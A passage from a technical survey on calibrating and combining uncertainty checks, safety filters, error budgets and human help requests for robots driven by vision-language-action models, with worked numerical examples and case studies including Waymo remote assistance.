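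*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) describes OCULAR, which adjusts the margin to the robot's surroundings. OCULAR compresses the camera's view of the ground ahead into a few numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, the robot's speed and the command to sort past movements into groups with similar prediction errors. Conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group. The robot's motion model predicts a region where the robot should end up, and OCULAR enlarges or shrinks that region using the group's threshold.

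They tested this in simulation on a simple robot that crossed floors with slippery patches, where it gained speed faster than its motion model predicted. The regions were supposed to contain the robot's next position and velocity 90% of the time. On slippery patches, the uncalibrated regions contained them 6% of the time. A single conformal threshold for the whole floor raised this to only 62% to 72%, and made the regions on normal floor 40 to 53 times larger than necessary. OCULAR reached at least 90% on both surfaces, with regions at most 15% larger than necessary. It used calibration data only from other maps.

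In 120 planning runs, the robot reached all its goals without a collision every time with OCULAR. It did so 12 times without calibration and never with the single threshold, which made the predicted regions so large that every possible plan seemed to end in a collision.

A designer could use the same idea to adjust the speed limit in the earlier example. If the arm might overshoot by 0.02 m when empty and 0.08 m with a full pan, treating overshoot as an error in distance gives limits of 0.36 and 0.24 m/s, respectively.

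The calibration data must already include some ice, though. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time and holds only if the robot sees obstacles perfectly. A 10% chance of leaving the predicted region at each step would be high for a robot working near people, although leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean hitting anything.

### What a filter can't prevent

A robot can deliver the wrong medicine without coming close to a collision. The filter would not intervene, because its calculation doesn't include what the person needs. In tests by Cui and colleagues, VLAs similarly made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object when several objects looked alike.

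A robot can't keep a safety margin around an obstacle it hasn't detected. A 5 cm margin helps if the robot slightly misjudges where a glass is, but not if its depth camera sees straight through the glass. Dean and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the sensor readings contain enough information to work out the true situation. Wilkinson and colleagues found that, even with noise-free simulated sensors, hidden obstacles and objects slipping in the gripper caused some of the remaining collisions.

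One remedy is to treat unseen space as unsafe. Under Marques and Berenson's guarantee, a movement counts as safe only if the predicted region lies within areas the robot has already seen. But a robot with this rule couldn't reach behind a cereal box until it had found a better view.

Filtering can also put the controller in situations it wasn't trained for. Hu, Liu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the hand over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the VLA's training data. The VLA then behaved erratically and didn't return to the task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. They point out that the filter's corrections don't reach the VLA until it predicts its next chunk, so it can't plan a way round.

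### Protective functions in standards and products

Industrial robots had protective functions long before VLAs. The main international safety standard for them is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One of the ways it allows people and moving robots to share a space is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r,$$

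where $S_h$ is how far the person could move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far someone could reach into the area before the sensor detects them. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m before it stops. The robot, initially moving at 0.5 m/s, covers about 0.13 m. If the two position uncertainties total 0.10 m, the minimum distance is 0.87 m plus $C$. Perception error is an added distance here, as it was in the barrier function.

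The standard also requires protective functions to be reliable. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades them by how often they could fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The studies of VLA filters report collisions per attempt instead, and even VLPSA's rate was 8.8% on a benchmark designed to cause collisions. These filters can reduce collisions, but their results don't show that they could replace a certified protective stop.

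Google DeepMind describes a layered approach for Gemini Robotics 1.5. The model reasons about whether a request is safe before it acts, and separate low-level systems on the robot handle hazards such as collisions.

### When stopping is unsafe

If a filter finds no safe movement, it still has to send the motors a command. KNOWS commands the arm to stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the VLA's original action, which may be the movement the filter was trying to prevent. Stopping is usually the better choice, but it isn't always safe. In the earlier example with the approaching arm, the robot's hand had to back away because the gap would have kept shrinking if it had stopped. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that avoiding a fast obstacle may require the arm to move faster than its motors allow.

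The way a robot stops also affects safety. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately, braking before cutting the power, and braking with the power left on. Cutting the power immediately is simple and reliable for an arm with brakes on its joints, but it would make a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid hitting. Some grippers also open when they lose power, which is dangerous if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

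A robot therefore needs a suitable fallback for each situation, such as lowering the pan onto the nearest clear surface or stepping into a stable stance. The designer has to reserve enough time and space for the fallback. If putting the pan down takes two seconds, the robot has to start while it still has at least two seconds of safe movement left.

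## Combining several checks in one robot

A robot could use all of these checks at once: a plan check, a confidence measure inside the VLA, a failure monitor, a success detector and a safety filter. Each has its own error rate, and testing them one at a time doesn't show how those rates combine.

### Adding up error rates

Suppose the plan is wrong in at most 5% of tasks, and the controller fails on a correct plan at most 10% of the time. A task fails either because the plan is wrong or because the plan is right and the controller fails, so

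$$P(\text{task fails}) \le P(\text{plan wrong}) + P(\text{controller fails} \mid \text{plan right}) \le 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15,$$

and the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks. This is an example of the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. It is slightly pessimistic here, because only 95% of tasks have a correct plan for the controller to fail on. The exact worst case is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

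In the kitchen test by Ren and colleagues, 13% of plans were wrong and the controller failed on about 13% of the correct ones. Adding the two rates gives an overall failure rate of at most 26%, and the actual rate was 24%.

A designer can also work backwards, by choosing a total error rate and dividing it among the layers. With a total of 15% and five layers, an equal split gives each layer 3%. The designer can instead give a larger share to the layer that is hardest to improve. Smaller shares need more calibration data. A conformal guarantee at 15% needs at least 6 examples, and one at 3% needs at least 33. KnowNo's guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration data, and two such guarantees hold together with at least 98% probability.

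The budget also has to cover every type of failure. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats each robot's decision at each step as part of one long sequence, so a single guarantee can cover 30 decisions by three robots over ten steps. But that guarantee assumes the robots carry out their skills successfully, so developers would have to measure execution failures separately and include them in the budget.

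### Calibrating the whole chain

Instead of adding separate guarantees, a team can calibrate all the layers together. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, compared the two approaches on software that finds names in text, links them to a knowledge base and classifies them. The joint method takes the highest doubt score from any stage,

$$s_{\max} = \max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_K),$$

and sets one conformal threshold for it, much as KnowNo does with the least confident step of a plan.

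| Calibration | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately, at the full target | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| Each stage separately, with the error budget split | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| All stages jointly | 96.4% | 76.6% |

With six artificial stages, separate calibration at 90% covered only about 53% of cases, which is what $0.9^6$ predicts.

The joint method's results are less convincing. It missed the 80% target, and its 96.4% is well above the 90.1% that the theory allows unless many scores are tied. A bigger problem is that Kotte scores each stage by the probability the model gives to its own top answer, so a confidently wrong answer counts as covered. The experiment shows how separate thresholds combine, but it doesn't show that joint calibration makes the output more reliable.

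A robotics team can avoid this problem by calibrating on task outcomes. The team runs complete tasks with every layer and check switched on, and counts how many fail without an alarm. Nineteen tasks in a row without such a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 15%, since $0.85^{19}$ is about 0.046. This figure includes any tendency for the layers to fail together. However, it doesn't identify the layer at fault, so separate error rates are still useful for finding out what to fix. It also becomes outdated when any layer changes.

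### How one check changes the cases that reach the next

Suppose a team tests its controller on 1,000 correct plans. In 800 of them, the bowl is on an open counter, and the controller fails 5% of the time. In the other 200, the bowl is at the back of a shelf, and the controller fails 30% of the time. That makes 40 + 60 = 100 failures, or 10% overall, which is within the budget.

The team then adds a plan check, and a person takes over every task it flags. Counters often hold several similar bowls, so the check flags half of the counter tasks and none of the shelf tasks. With the same controller, the robot now attempts 400 counter tasks and 200 shelf tasks and fails at 20 + 60 = 80 of them, or 13.3%.

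The check still reduced failures from 100 to 80 over the same 1,000 commands. But the risk when the robot goes ahead by itself is now 13.3%, not the 10% the team measured. Any monitor threshold the team set before adding the plan check has the same problem, because it was based on a different mix of tasks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that coverage on selected cases can be far below the stated rate.

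In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a team can restore the guarantee by calibrating each threshold on new examples. Suppose a team has 400 tasks and wants 90% coverage at each of two checks. It sets the first threshold using 200 tasks, then applies it to the other 200. If 180 of those pass, the second threshold is the 163rd smallest of their scores. A new task then stays within both thresholds at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time.

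Using the same 200 tasks to set both thresholds can break the guarantee because those tasks, unlike a new task, helped set the first threshold that they then passed. The effect is tiny if the scoring method is fixed. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, with 40 calibration cases, coverage falls from 25% to 24.4%. The loss of coverage can be much larger if the team also retrains the second check on tasks that passed the first, because the check may then give those tasks unusually low scores. If the team reuses every calibration case this way, no finite threshold is safe in the worst case.

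In a simulated three-stage supply chain, using new examples at each stage gave 82.0% coverage against a target of 81.8%. The method would take more work on a robot, because someone would have to set up and label a physical attempt for each task in the second group.

Retraining the controller causes a similar problem for the checks above it. An earlier estimate of whether "pick up the bowl" will work still describes the old controller. Li and colleagues' retrained action network, for example, was better than the old one in some conditions and worse in others. With the old success estimates, a robot would ask for help it no longer needed and go ahead with movements it had become worse at. Policy steering needs recalibration after learning for the same reason. A check that only measures whether an instruction is vague can keep its threshold, because vagueness doesn't depend on the controller.

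### False alarms from several checks

If five independent checks each interrupt 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, together they interrupt

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of them. Functional conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because its limit covers a whole attempt but only one monitor. If all five checks ran at each step of a ten-step task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, only 8% of good attempts would finish without an interruption ($0.95^{50}$).

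To keep the total at 5%, each check could interrupt only about 1% of good attempts, so it would miss more failures. Requiring two alarms before the robot stops would cut the share of good attempts interrupted from 23% to about 2%. But if only the plan check can detect that the robot has chosen the metal bowl, its alarm alone won't stop the robot. Requiring two alarms makes sense among checks that look for the same mistake, although their false alarms are also the most likely to coincide, which reduces the benefit.

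A slower model could review the alarms before they reach a person. If it dismissed 80% of the false alarms, a person would hear about fewer than 5% of good attempts. If it also dismissed 10% of the real ones, a detection rate of 80% would fall to 72%. The team would have to measure both dismissal rates on cases that had already raised an alarm, because the slower model would review only those cases.

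### The people who answer

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check images of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a simple rule, and one with alerts from a learned policy.

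The simple rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy was trained on simulated missions, using records of how well the robot progressed by itself and how much it gained from human help. It tended to raise an alert when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to help.

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
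|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep checking on the robot, so eliminating requests doesn't necessarily make supervision easier. From the averages, the simple rule produced about 9 unhelpful alerts per session and the learned policy about 4, with only a small drop in helpful alerts, from about 8 to 7. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Most participants were new to supervising robots, and ten minutes is too short to show whether people start ignoring alerts after a month.

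An operator may also be busy when the request arrives. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, used 33,079 transport requests from a German hospital to simulate delivery robots that needed staff to load and unload them. A dispatch rule designed to reduce late deliveries started 46% of robot missions when no transport worker was free, compared with 18% when the simulation assigned the same number of missions at random. Sending robots only when someone was free to help halved the calls to staff and made deliveries less late, mostly because it used robots less often. Human transport alone had the lowest average lateness. The service times were assumptions, so these results don't predict what would happen on a real ward.

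With many robots, requests may arrive all at once. Waymo's driverless taxis can ask a remote worker for information when they are unsure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 such workers on duty for 3,000 cars. If each car asked one question every ten hours, the workers could easily handle the five questions arriving each minute. But if 1,500 cars asked at about the same time and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

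In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

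A person's quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and the NTSB is still investigating.

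The car's uncertainty check had worked and led to the right question. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance in 2026, points out that every company had claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that this case casts doubt on the claim. An error budget therefore needs to include a share for wrong answers to such questions.

### How far the arm moves during a check

An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 0.5 m during a two-second query to a large model. The table shows how far it would travel while waiting for other kinds of check, not counting braking distance.

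| Check | Delay | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter running 1,000 times a second | 1 ms | 0.25 mm |
| Check on each action chunk | Up to 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| Success detector running once a second, with 0.25 s to compute | Up to 1.25 s | 31 cm |
| Query to a large model | 2 s | 50 cm |
| Help from a person, as in Jiang and colleagues' study | 11–14 s | 2.8–3.5 m |

At 0.25 m/s, a bowl whose rim is 10 cm from the microwave's door frame will hit the frame in 0.4 seconds. A two-second query can prevent the collision only if the robot starts it at least 50 cm away, or slows to less than 0.05 m/s. A fast check can pause the arm while a slower one identifies the problem. A needless pause delays the robot by a couple of seconds, which is much better than calling a person unnecessarily. This works only where the robot can pause safely.

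The deadline for a check depends on when the harm would happen. A bowl that slips can reach the floor in under half a second, so the check for slipping has to run inside the control loop. Putting the wrong bowl in the microwave does no damage until someone turns the microwave on, so a 12-second question is fast enough to catch that mistake, provided the robot asks it before then.

Connection delay is only part of a person's response time. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, not counting the time someone takes to look at the scene and decide. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m in 250 milliseconds. Senator Markey's office found that delays varied between companies, which seem to be setting their own limits for a safe delay.

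Slow answers also become outdated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests tracking the age of each subgoal so that the robot can recognise stale guidance. The robot could track the age of check results too. If a model approves a movement from an image that is two seconds old, someone walking at 1 m/s could have moved 2 m since then. The survey also describes HiRT, which combines a slow vision-language model with a fast controller. HiRT raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75% but made little difference on static ones.

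### How a signal loses its meaning

Even a fast, well-calibrated uncertainty signal is useless if the next layer never receives it or misinterprets it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal by what it is about, how the system uses it, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal passes from one component to another, even if its numerical value stays the same.

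Suppose a user asks for "the cup", and there is a blue one and a red one. The planner gives the blue cup a probability of 0.55 and the red cup 0.40. It chooses the blue one but sends the controller only "pick up the cup". The controller reaches for whichever cup is easier to grasp and is 95% confident that the grasp will work.

| | The planner's 0.55 | The controller's 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | Whether the user means the blue cup | Whether the grasp will work |
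| How the robot uses it | To choose a cup | To decide whether to stop the arm |
| Where it is available | Only inside the planner | In the controller and its monitor |
| Whose uncertainty it is | The planner's | The controller's |
| Who acts on it | The planner, once | The monitor, at every chunk |

The command leaves out both the choice of cup and the uncertainty about that choice. No check below the planner can recover the 0.55, even with a better-calibrated controller, because that number was about what the user wanted and the controller has only the camera images and the four-word command.

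Xia and colleagues describe three ways a signal can go wrong after crossing an interface. In object drift, people or software treat doubt about one thing as doubt about another, for instance if an operator's screen shows the 0.95 chance of a good grasp as the chance that the user will get the right cup. In role mismatch, people or software use a signal for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, a score that is good enough for choosing which recordings to review may be too unreliable for deciding when to stop an arm. In semantic drift, a conversion changes what the number means. If software averaged 0.55 and 0.95, the result of 0.75 would be neither the chance of the right cup nor the chance of a good grasp.

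Xia and colleagues propose making uncertainty part of the agreed format for messages between components. The planner could send "pick up the blue cup" with a note that there is a 40% chance the user meant the red one, so the robot should ask first. The note should probably go to the software that supervises the controller, because a VLA trained on short commands might respond badly to the extra text. They acknowledge that more detailed signals are harder to pass on, because every component that receives them must be able to use them. Their survey covers language-model systems in general and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

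### Passing uncertainty on

In Judgment-in-the-Loop, the controller already passes uncertainty upwards by sending the estimate $q$ to the software that decides when Astra should take over. *LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that outputs its progress, its next intended event and the reliability of its action alongside the action itself, so other software can read all three while the robot moves.

A planner can also carry uncertainty forward to later decisions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), a language model records its confidence and the reason for any uncertainty with each action. Both stay in its memory, so a later step might be based on "I put the cup in the cabinet, confidence 0.6, because I couldn't see whether it was the blue one" instead of just "I put the cup in the cabinet."

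If the confidence is below a threshold, the model produces three new proposals that address the stated doubt, and the system picks the action with the highest total confidence. Suppose two proposals are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and one is to open the cabinet, with 0.95. The system picks the fridge because its total is 1.5, even though the cabinet proposal has the highest individual confidence.

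In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model gives high-level commands such as opening a fridge, keeping the model's uncertainty in memory reduced the calibration error of its confidence at the last step from 0.306 to 0.109. The Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved only from 0.258 to 0.220. The memory therefore seems to have made the model less overconfident without making its confidence much better at predicting which attempts would fail.

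Adding the reconsideration step gave a last-step calibration error of 0.174, worse than memory alone but better than the original. In this test, the same language model carried the uncertainty from one decision to the next and could read its own explanations. A VLA that receives "pick up the cup, confidence 0.55" would need training to respond to the confidence value.
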